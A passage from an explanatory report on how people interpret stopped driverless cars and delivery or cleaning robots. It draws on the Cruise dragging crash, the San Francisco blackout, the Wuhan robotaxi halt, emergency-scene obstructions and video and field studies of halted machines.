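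A Cruise contractor found evidence against that conclusion on the road, blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and photographed the trail. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona had seen more, and one later described the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and the sound of the bumps. But Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor, based on what remote assistance had reported. The first general message within Cruise about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, when an engineer who had examined the car's data posted it in a channel with 77 employees.

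Police and firefighters therefore had to manage without an explanation from the operator. A bystander called 911 two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called. Responders were on the scene by 9:37 p.m. and used the car's built-in communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman from under it. They evidently did not assume that the stopped car would stay where it was. This was a wise precaution, and they could take it only because the link let them reach someone.

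Cruise then gave the public a wrong account of the stop. Shortly after midnight, without knowing about the dragging, its press staff drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Senior leadership knew about the dragging by morning, but the staff kept giving reporters the same line into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. Forbes published the first report of the dragging on 6 October, and Cruise dropped the sentence a week later.

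In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), issued on 24 October, the California DMV found that the Cruise car's pull-over after its first stop, at 7 mph, had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The department concluded that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. It also accused the company of misrepresentation, because the video that DMV officials saw on 3 October had ended with the first stop.

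Cruise's staff told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that they had played, or tried to play, the whole video, and that a poor internet connection had interfered. The firm thought the evidence favoured their account but could not establish conclusively which video the department had seen. On 1 December the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not face penalties for giving incomplete information.

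### Why pulling over was the wrong stop

After most failures, it is better for a car to leave the traffic lanes than to stop in one. A car stranded in a lane may be hit from behind and blocks everyone else, which is why the rules in the EU and China favour a safer stopping place over the nearest one. This reasoning assumes that other traffic is the main danger and that the car can reach the kerb without hurting anybody.

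After a collision with a person, neither assumption is safe. The injured person is probably very close to the car, possibly in the area its sensors cover worst. The traffic behind has often stopped or slowed because drivers can see the crash. Moving the car then becomes the greatest danger, and a few metres are enough to cause severe harm. On Market Street, moving the car also had little benefit, because it was already in the outermost lane with a cycle lane to its right.

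According to Exponent, an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". A driver can get out and look under the car. The Cruise car's cameras captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and its software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

Koopman concludes from this that, before any vehicle moves after a collision, it should be clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. He would have the car wait briefly for its remote staff, even if it holds up traffic. He suspects that public anger about earlier Cruise cars stranded in the street may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. If so, pressure to reduce obstruction made a more dangerous problem worse, although neither commissioned report establishes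 that motive.

Waiting for remote staff would probably have helped here, since they connected within five seconds, but they would have had to read the scene correctly. The people watching from Arizona saw the woman on the bonnet, and the crash still went into Cruise's system as a minor collision. Requiring the car to stay put after hitting anything that might be a person, until somebody at the scene has looked, would be safer than relying on a quick judgement from a video feed. It would also block a lane, perhaps for many minutes.

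Existing rules on when a stopped vehicle may set off again might not have prevented the Cruise car from moving again. The EU's rule applies to a vehicle leaving a minimal risk condition, which the Cruise car had not yet reached. It had stopped briefly at the end of emergency braking, and the pull-over that followed was itself the minimal risk manoeuvre.

### Fifty minutes at a traffic light

A vehicle can also fail to move when people expect it to. *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* (Wilson, 2026) reports the account of a woman who posts videos as Emily and was stuck among stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light in May 2026. She said on camera that she had been there for 50 minutes, through about ten changes of the lights, and had called 911. The dispatcher told her that someone else had already called and that an officer was on the way.

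Her problem was mainly that the cars were in the way. She understood that they were stopped and empty, but she didn't know who could move them. She captioned her post "Who can I yell at because what?" and wondered aloud whether the officer would "argue with a ghost". An emergency line is a poor substitute for the operator's number, because the dispatcher could only send someone who couldn't move the cars either.

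Then one of the Waymos began to reverse, and Emily feared that it would hit another driver. Until then, the stopped car had seemed safe to ignore. Its movement opened a gap, and a woman from the car behind got out and guided Emily between the two Waymos. Emily thanked Waymo afterwards "for not moving while I did that". Both cars stayed still as she drove through, but she had not known whether they would.

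The driver who directed her could see the gap, but she had no better idea than Emily what the cars were about to do.

Waymo had not replied to Wilson's request for comment when the article appeared, so the cause of the halt remains unknown. The duration is Emily's own estimate. Ten cycles in 50 minutes would average five minutes each, much longer than usual at a city junction, so at least one of her figures is probably inaccurate. The 91-second video shows that she was stuck and that a car reversed, but not how long she had waited.

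Bystanders understood a stop better when they could see the reason for it. In a video posted on 6 December 2025, two Waymo cars blocked a San Francisco street and a third could not get past, while a resident complained that he was just trying to get out. The woman filming noticed that the cars seemed to have hit each other, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral*. Waymo confirmed that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" while turning in a dead-end street, so she had interpreted the cars' positions correctly. The street was still blocked, and a man in a yellow vest came to deal with it.

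### How much single cases can prove

Each of these cases shows that a particular kind of misunderstanding can happen, and the better records explain how it came about. The April 2022 video, read beside Cruise's email, shows that people do not always recognise when a car is moving to a safer place. It does not indicate how many police stops of driverless cars went smoothly, because people rarely post videos of a car waiting for an officer.

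The videos are also a biased selection. People film what surprises them, and others share the strangest clips. Emily's drew more than 4.3 million views. The police stop might have stayed obscure if Weintraub had not noticed it a week later. A misreading that ends with a pedestrian stepping back onto the kerb leaves no record.

Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), using past driving data and simulations, that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the faulty subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles, so the estimate implies 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions by then. There had been one, and a single event cannot narrow a range that wide. The estimate also covers only a rare type of collision and does not measure how often bystanders misjudge an ordinary stop.

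Official investigations start from small numbers too. NHTSA began examining whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Four reports are a good reason to investigate, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many pedestrians the cars had passed.

Bystanders' beliefs are even harder to establish. A recording shows what people did and sometimes captures a remark, but viewers have to guess what they thought. The officer who walked away from the Cruise car in 2022 may have thought it would stay put, or he may have been going to fetch his radio. The word "fleeing" came largely from people who watched the clip later for entertainment, and many of them were surely joking.

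Even the long investigation of the 2023 crash provides little information on this point. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but, as Koopman notes, no outsiders. Smith (2024) pointed out that the report also contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with General Motors, another client of the law firm. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

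Experts can also draw different conclusions from the same figures. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, but concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman took the same calculation as evidence that the car had been too slow to brake. Both had the car's recordings, accurate to hundredths of a second. There is no comparable record of what the people on the pavement thought the car was doing, and the only way to find out would have been to ask them soon afterwards.

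## Incident records: mass stops and emergency scenes

Each of the two Cruise cases centered on one car. When dozens of cars from the same fleet stop at the same time, bystanders at every junction have to work out what the cars are doing, and the operator has to deal with them all at once. At an emergency scene there may be only one car, but the crews have no time to work out what it is doing.

### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

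Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission contain the fullest account of the blackout of 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, the fire department and the 911 centre. In the table below, the times for Waymo's fleet come from the company and those for the emergency services from the city.

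| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic signals begin to go dark, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power, and 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
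| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them a car stopped for a confirmation check, and from about 5 p.m. responses were often slow.

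Such a backlog can outlast the surge that caused it. In an invented example, remote staff can answer ten requests a minute but twelve arrive, so the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait twelve minutes for an answer. If the rate then drops to eight requests a minute, the backlog takes another hour to clear. This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, although cars with passengers were also still finishing their trips.

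Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the area that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo cautioned that the total includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, because only an expert who reviews each stop can tell whether the car needed help.

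Several accounts counted each of the 1,593 stops as a separate car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) referred to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, referred to over 1,500 stalled ones. The 829 cars in the area averaged just under two long stops each. The number a person could have seen standing still at any one moment was much lower than either figure.

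Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then voluntarily disclosed the total but not how long the stops lasted. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA's summary. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a typical stop lasted.

The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, counted differently and found 42 separate incidents that people had reported between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 incidents involved more than one car. This count is certainly too low, because transit controllers told the agency about other cases that nobody had time to record.

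The two filings also differ on the early afternoon. Waymo found no notable problems until about 5 p.m., but by then the fire department had already moved one of the company's cars and dispatchers had been calling its hotline for roughly two hours. Both accounts could be accurate if only a few cars were in trouble at that stage, since so few could obstruct a fire engine without standing out in the fleet's statistics.

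### One signal for several kinds of stop

Mission Local (2025) described groups of two to five Waymos stalled at different corners, blinking red lights in the rain. Long lines of drivers waited behind some of the cars, while other drivers went past.

A blinking car at one of these corners might have been waiting for an answer from a remote assistant, boxed in behind another Waymo that was waiting for one, or unable to continue and in need of a technician or a tow truck. In the evening, some cars had pulled over on Waymo's instructions and were waiting to return to a depot. The published descriptions don't establish that all these cars used their hazard lights, but the lights would have been consistent with any of these explanations.

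At least 24 in 25 of the long-stopped Waymos eventually drove off by themselves. If the stops she met were typical, a motorist who took every one for a broken-down car would have been wrong at least that often. But if she assumed that the car ahead was about to go, she might have sat behind it for a long time.

During the blackout, even a bystander who knew exactly how Waymo's system worked could not have predicted which of five cars at a corner would leave first. Drivers at an ordinary four-way stop take turns by order of arrival, so anyone watching can see whose turn it is. A Waymo's turn also depended on its place in a queue of requests to the company's remote staff. An anonymous commenter on the technology forum Hacker News recalled seeing about two cars moving among perhaps twenty stopped ones at 6 p.m., "randomly to an observer". One such recollection is weak evidence, but it fits the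 mechanism that Waymo described.

Better lamps could have removed some of the doubt. A car's software records that the car is waiting for an answer, and it receives the answer before the car moves. The lamps could therefore show whether a car might set off at any time or was out of service, and they could change a few seconds before it left. They could not show how long the wait would be, because that depended on the remote staff.

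It is harder to tell whether anyone misjudged a car that evening. Tyler Cervini, who lives beside a junction where five Waymos had stopped, told Fortune that his Uber driver "had to swerve through them to pick me up" and seemed extremely frustrated. The driver seems to have recognized the cars as obstacles. The motorists in the lines that Mission Local described may have expected the cars in front to move, or they may have had no room to pass.

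In seven of the 42 incidents, stationary Waymos blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's bus and rail network, and delayed one by 41 minutes. A Muni driver who understood exactly what the car was doing could still have been stuck behind it.

### Competing explanations of the backlog

Waymo says its cars behaved as designed but its remote assistance was too slow for the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its service and had not yet adapted them to its present scale. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, attributed the trouble to the scale of the blackout combined with the system's "cautious approach" to fully dark signals. KQED reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for roughly 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars.

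Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety engineer, agreed that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and argued that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's timeline, it suspended service about an hour after the surge in requests. The suspension came more than three and a half hours after firefighters arrived at the substation.

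Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that the delay occurred because company protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations, so Waymo did not immediately cancel trips in progress. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the power company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Koopman is probably right that suspending service earlier would have helped, since fewer cars would have been on the road at 5 p.m. But the cars already out would still have needed somewhere to park while Waymo's own facilities were losing power.

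Smith offered three guesses in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before the company had explained what happened. Wireless communications might have been down, preventing remote assistants from advising the cars. The assistants might have given advice that the cars' software rejected. Or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly, by failing to sort them by urgency or reassign them, which can lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

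The first guess has some support. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. But Waymo attributed the waits to late answers and did not mention lost connections, so a communications failure was at most a secondary cause. There is no public evidence for or against the second guess. Waymo's account of a backlog is close to the third. According to SFCTA, the company has since set up a kind of triage for operational problems, which suggests that its earlier handling of them was inadequate.

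Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the front is waiting for an answer, answering the car behind it first won't get either car moving. A company that treats each car as independent could therefore answer many requests without clearing a junction.

The three explanations differ most on whether the cars should have been standing in the lanes at all. Waymo regards the waits as sensible but too long, and Koopman mainly criticizes how the company ran its fleet. Smith objects to the design, and he cited the jams as a reason for the minimum standard he wants in J3016. In his view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably a Level 3 system. If he is right, a larger remote staff would shorten such pauses but would not make the system Level 4.

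Based on its own diagnosis, Waymo has set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This should reduce waiting at dark junctions, but cars will also cross more of them without an assistant's confirmation. It is difficult to judge how much safety the confirmations had added, because Waymo gave the commission no figure for how often an assistant had told a car to wait.

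The remedy also doesn't change what a waiting car shows to people outside, and it would do little for cars that stopped because of blocked roads or lost connections. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports Koopman's view that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking.

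### Wuhan, March 2026

A mass stop in China began with lost connections, the same problem Smith had guessed at in San Francisco. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go. At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, its cars in Wuhan halted abruptly and turned on their hazard lights, Information Age reported. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

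*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article published a hundred days later by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, gave a lower count of 80 to 100 cars and a more specific cause. It reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy", and they stopped where they were, many on the city's main ring roads.

A stopped Apollo Go car in Wuhan and a stopped Waymo in San Francisco would have looked much alike, each an empty or nearly empty car in a lane with its hazard lights flashing. Most of the Waymos drove on by themselves once they got an answer, but police in Wuhan received reports of cars that could not move at all. A motorist who had learned what the flashing lights meant in one city would have misread them in the other.

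Speed made the Wuhan stop more dangerous. Futurism, relaying an investigation by Wired, reported at least three crashes. In one, a driver hit a stranded car from behind after the vehicle in front of him suddenly changed lanes to avoid it, leaving him little time to react. He crashed because he saw the car too late, not because he misunderstood the stop. He needed an earlier warning that the lane was blocked, and knowing whether the taxi would move again would not have helped him. A human driver who breaks down on a fast road can set out a warning triangle well behind the car, but an empty car has nobody to do this.

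People inside the taxis had no better information. The Republic reported that some were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who pressed the emergency button repeatedly, only for the calls to disconnect, and who rang customer service more than twenty times before anyone answered. Motorists outside, who had no such button, would have had little chance of reaching the operator.

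Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April, and by 3 August people could again order its cars in three districts. Fortune (2026) reported that Beijing halted new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide a few weeks after the stop. China's draft mandatory standard, completed in June, requires the onboard system to choose a reasonable response by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This rule addresses the cause of the Wuhan stop and would probably reduce the number of cars that halt in a fast lane, but it does not specify what the car's lights should signal to the driver behind.

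A smaller incident had already happened in San Francisco in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of the North Beach neighbourhood and could not clear the road, according to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026). The city described the incident when it challenged a decision that had allowed Cruise to expand its service. As in Wuhan, the accounts describe the blocked streets but not what other drivers thought the cars were doing.

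### Emergency scenes

In an open letter of 8 July 2026, the US federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), warned developers of driverless systems of a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wrote that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to signs such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a shortcoming in what a system was designed to do or how well it does it, as opposed to a broken part. He argued that emergency scenes are too common for developers to excuse as edge cases.

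Morrison's letter asked developers to put their resources into the problem at once and announced meetings by the end of the month. It is good evidence of how seriously the agency takes such interference, but it contains no order, count or individual case, so it doesn't establish how often the interference happens. The letter also groups vehicles that should have stopped with vehicles that stopped in the wrong place. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene has failed to stop, so bystanders have no safe stop to interpret, and the cases relevant to how they read stops are the blocked ambulances.

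San Francisco's dispatch records for the blackout give the times of three such cases. When the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., it had to move a Waymo car so that other units could get in. The crew evidently judged that the car would not leave in time by itself. Moving it took up the time of firefighters who had other work to do.

At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. Emergency staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 to ask it to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The staff knew that the car was stuck and whom to call, but their calls did not get it moved.

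The third case began with a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m. The city sent messages to the driverless-car companies at 5:32 and 5:37 asking them to keep out of the area. A Waymo nevertheless blocked Grant Avenue completely and held up a fire unit. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

The hotline delayed dispatchers throughout the afternoon and evening. They called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A 2024 state law sets a limit of 30 seconds, but operators did not have to meet it until July 2026. The hotline had also caused trouble before the blackout, on 8 June 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes produced no effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text message from the mayor.

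Even an operator who answers immediately may not be able to help. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle, so firefighters have to do it. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how vehicles can leave a minimal risk condition, describes scenarios in which the remote operator may have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk of harm. Firefighters at the scene can sometimes resolve this dilemma because they can see all around the car and stop traffic.

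On 1 March 2026, the day before that hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Three people died and 14 went to hospital, according to Tandon and colleagues. The car had stalled in the middle of the road near the scene and stayed there until first responders took the wheel and steered it aside. The responders needed to know that the car would not clear the road by itself and that they could safely get in and drive it, not why it had stopped. A more legible stop could have shortened the time they took to learn that they had to move it and could do so safely, but the published accounts do not establish how long that was.

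In an earlier, less urgent case in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather, as they were designed to. Some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and police officers moved them. The cars also limited how far ahead other drivers could see, so even drivers who recognised them as parked had a harder time judging the road beyond.

A misreading is more plausible in a Los Angeles case from September 2025, when a food-delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road in Hollywood and held up a fire engine. Tandon and colleagues attribute the delay to the robot's failure to recognise an emergency vehicle. But the driver also had to guess whether the robot would finish crossing, turn back or stay where it was. A robot that had plainly shut down would have been easier to steer around, or to pick up and move, than one that might start moving again.

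### When stopping fails

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon and colleagues at two University of California campuses set out to explain such incidents together. Their table contains eleven entries. Five come from one hearing of the California Assembly's transportation committee in April 2024, and the others from local television, the news site Axios and city documents. The researchers concede that the sample is small and incomplete, but they intend it to be representative of the problems cars have in dealing with people. Readers can't check whether it is, because the paper doesn't describe how they searched for incidents or decided which to include.

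Some entries probably overlap. One, from a television report, describes the Cruise car that San Francisco police pulled over in April 2022. Another, from the hearing, describes a car that "drove away from police officers", very likely the same car. Entries from the hearing use the year of the testimony, so the October 2023 dragging of the pedestrian appears under 2024.

The researchers label each incident by the part of the driving software that fell short. Perception is recognizing what is around the car, planning is choosing a path, and control is following that path by steering, braking and accelerating. They classify a car that drove into fallen power lines at an emergency scene as a perception failure, the Austin cars that parked badly in the storm as a planning failure, and the North Beach cluster as a control failure. Seven of the eleven incidents have two labels. Control appears in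 seven incidents, planning in six and perception in five, but there are too few cases, chosen in an unknown way, to show reliably which weakness is most common.

Two of the classifications do not fit the more detailed records well. The paper treats the police stop as a failure of control and recommends that cars learn to understand spoken instructions. Cruise said publicly that the car had pulled over at the nearest safe location as intended, and mentioned only in a later reply to Crowe that its staff had directed the move. On either account the car did what Cruise wanted, but the officer had no warning. The paper also states that the car that dragged the pedestrian caused more harm by stopping suddenly, but according to the California DMV, the added risk of injury came from the car's movement after it had stopped.

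The classification also has no category for mistakes by people outside the vehicle. A car can correctly perceive a dark traffic signal, plan to wait for confirmation and hold its brakes as intended, and the driver behind can still have no idea what it will do. Under this classification nothing has failed, or at most the plan to wait was poor.

Still, the paper's cases support its main conclusion well, since a few clear examples are enough to show that stopping is not always safe. A stop reduces the immediate risk of a collision but can block traffic and emergency crews. The researchers want cars that recognise who is directing traffic and follow gestures and spoken requests, with remote staff as a backup. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though under controlled conditions without smoke or a blocked view.

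If gesture recognition worked reliably, an officer could wave a stopped car forward without a phone call, which would shorten many obstructions. The officer would also need some sign that the car had registered the gesture. Otherwise she could not tell whether it was about to move or had missed the gesture, and she might step in front of it. The paper calls for two-way communication but devotes most of its review to what the car should understand. It does mention IEEE P3474, a draft standard for measuring whether people can understand and predict an automated vehicle's behaviour in ambiguous situations.

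The researchers also complain that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently and in separate systems, and they see a need for a central one. San Francisco has asked the commission to publish the number, duration and location of long stops. Both changes would improve the record of obstruction. The easiest way to find out how bystanders misread the cars may be through the city's 311 line for non-emergency calls, which took reports of 32 of the 42 blackout incidents. Its operators could ask callers what they had thought the car was about to do.

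## Video and field studies of halted vehicles and robots

Researchers film halts or collect footage that other people have posted, then work out moment by moment how each party responded to the other. This tells them more about ordinary halts than calls to a city line, which cover only the stops that annoyed someone enough to phone. Most of the encounters they have analysed this way lasted no more than a minute or two and left no other record. In nearly all of them, the machine had paused or got stuck rather than made a safe stop in the full sense, so the studies are most informative about whether people can tell that a halted machine is going to move.

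### From footage to findings

The method comes from ethnomethodology, the sociological study of how people make their everyday conduct understandable to one another, and from conversation analysis, which studies how each turn responds to the one before. On a street, the turns are movements, and their meaning can depend on timing. A pedestrian's step aside makes room for a robot if it comes before the robot changes direction, but a second later the pedestrian is getting out of its way.

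In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) used the method to study two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, in a large European airport. They filmed for six hours, watched all the footage, and picked out 40 clips of ten seconds to three minutes. Some showed something going wrong and others an unusually smooth encounter. The researchers discussed the clips as a group and transcribed 22 shorter ones movement by movement. They wanted to explain how an encounter unfolds, so they did not count how often anything happened.

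### Halts that look like offers

*The Halting Problem*, presented by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen at a 2023 conference, applied the same kind of analysis to cars. The 18 hours of footage it analysed came from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023), and showed Waymo cars and Teslas. Teslas at that time needed a person at the wheel to supervise the software, so they did not have an automated driving system as SAE International defines it, but people outside the cars had much the same trouble with Teslas as with Waymos.

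Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes a car that stopped for 11 seconds near a family of four. When they started to cross, the car moved, and they jumped back. The car had only paused, but the family sensibly took the stop as a signal to cross, because a driver who stops beside people at the roadside is normally letting them cross, and 11 seconds is long enough to remove most doubts.

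Similar confusion arises between vehicles. A self-driving car seems to wait for another car, then starts to move just as the other driver does. Both stop again, and it is unclear who should go. The misread stop leaves both cars blocking the road until one goes first.

*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes stopping as one of several elements of movement that drivers combine to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. Others include their speed, their position and the gaps they leave. This helps to explain why people read the same halt in different ways. A halt beside a waiting family is an offer. If another driver has already stopped to let the car through and it stays put, it seems to have refused the offer or missed it. If nobody is waiting and the road is clear, the most likely explanation is a fault.

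Software can produce these signals without anyone intending them. In Brown's earlier study of 93 online videos, described in Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist*, a driver took the gap between two self-driving cars as a polite invitation to merge, when the system was only keeping a safe distance. A car that brakes because its software has detected an obstacle can look equally polite.

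### Robots that stop in people's way

A couple and a mother with her child were crossing an airport hall when a cleaning robot stopped in the middle of their path. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way in time. Both groups stopped too. After a few seconds, the couple went round one side of the robot and the mother and child went round the other. Almost at once, the robot set off into the mother and child's path, and she had to pull the child along, nearly at a run, to get past.

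Brown and colleagues conclude that the robot's halt was not a yield, although the two passengers' next moves made sense only if it was. People constantly adjust to each other's adjustments when they walk, but the robot did not respond to the passengers' new route. Their attempt to resolve the stand-off therefore put them back in its way.

Delivery robots cause similar trouble on pavements. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed robots run by Starship Technologies in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. The six-wheeled robots are knee-high and weigh about 35 kilograms. One pedestrian was walking a few metres behind a robot when it slowed, drifted across the pavement and braked so hard that its rear wheels left the ground. The pedestrian swung out an arm for balance and had started to step round the robot when it rolled forward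 again. The researchers could see no obstruction that would explain the braking.

In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) analyse this incident in more detail, along with others from the same fieldwork, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The later paper gives about 6 hours of footage and the earlier one about 12, probably because two cameras were running at once.

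The later paper also describes people who changed course well before a robot did anything. Two pedestrians approaching a robot on a narrow pavement moved into single file early and squeezed past a post along the kerb. The researchers infer that the pair expected to do all the avoiding themselves. If they are right, some people have stopped trying to interpret what a robot will do and just go round it. That works with a 35-kilogram robot, but the same habit would be dangerous around cars.

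In two other airport episodes, the robot was mainly an obstruction. One robot got stuck behind a luggage trolley as passengers came off a plane, and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away. Another halted in front of a toilet door while the people waiting there stared at it. They didn't need a better explanation of the halt to see that the door was blocked, and they could do nothing about the robot.

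### Stuck robots and the people who help

Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied Starship's robots in Tallinn, where snow often stopped them. Dobrosovestnova's doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025), gives the fullest account. In December 2021 she watched the robots for one to two hours a day on four days, and ordered three deliveries so that she could follow the robots to her door. She also collected 194 social media posts about them.

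Dobrosovestnova saw people help a robot five times. In three cases the robot was stuck in snow, and a passer-by cleared the snow with a foot or gave the robot a gentle push. In the other two, one person lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's path and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing. The English researchers also filmed a passer-by interrupting their journey to press a crossing button for a robot.

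In all these cases the cause of the halt was visible, and removing it took no knowledge of robots. Anyone who has driven in snow recognises spinning wheels. The pedestrian behind the braking robot, by contrast, could not have helped, because there was nothing to remove. Some Tallinn robots also gave spoken explanations. One person posted that a robot stuck in the snow had played a synthesised voice message asking for help.

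People's feelings about the robots also mattered. Many posts called them cute or little, and several described them as hard-working. One commenter considered helping a moral duty and was angry with someone who had filmed a struggling robot without helping it. Apart from reindeer stickers on some of them at Christmas, the robots had no human or animal features, so people were responding largely to their size and visible effort.

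Others had reasons to hold back. One commenter always wanted to help but wondered whether stuck robots were like young animals, which people should leave alone because the mother will come for them. Another wasn't sure that helping was allowed. Some thought developers needed to see the failures to fix them, and others objected to doing unpaid work for a company. Dobrosovestnova cites Weinberg and colleagues, who found in 2023 that lack of information was a main reason people were reluctant to respond to a robot that asked for help. These people recognised that the robot was in trouble but did not know what a stranger should do.

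Tallinn police came across a delivery robot that nobody had helped. In a Facebook post quoted in Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*, they said it could not move forwards or backwards and was "looking around with a sad face" because no car would stop for it. An officer got out to see if he could help, and just then the robot freed itself. The officers then stopped the traffic so that it could cross.

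The sad face was surely a joke, but the post gives two different explanations for the stop. A robot stuck in snow needs a push, while one waiting for a gap in traffic needs someone to stop the cars. This robot may have needed both. It also started moving just as a person came to help. That did no harm with a small robot, but a car that did the same could injure someone standing in front of it.

How often people walk past is harder to establish. In Tallinn, few passers-by ignored the robots completely, and many stopped to take pictures. In the English towns, people hardly seemed to notice them. Starship had been operating in Milton Keynes since 2018, so familiarity may explain the difference, but the English robots also weren't driving through snowdrifts as the Tallinn robots were. Dobrosovestnova did not count the robots that got stuck, so her five cases don't give a rate of helping.

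### What people went by

People used a robot's position to judge whether it had halted on purpose. A robot at the kerb of a signalled crossing was clearly waiting for the light, and passers-by knew how to respond. A robot in the middle of a hall could be yielding, cleaning or broken. Brown and colleagues suggest that a robot waiting for a lift should stand where people can see that it is waiting, instead of simply stopping nearby. Designers could apply the same idea to safe stops.

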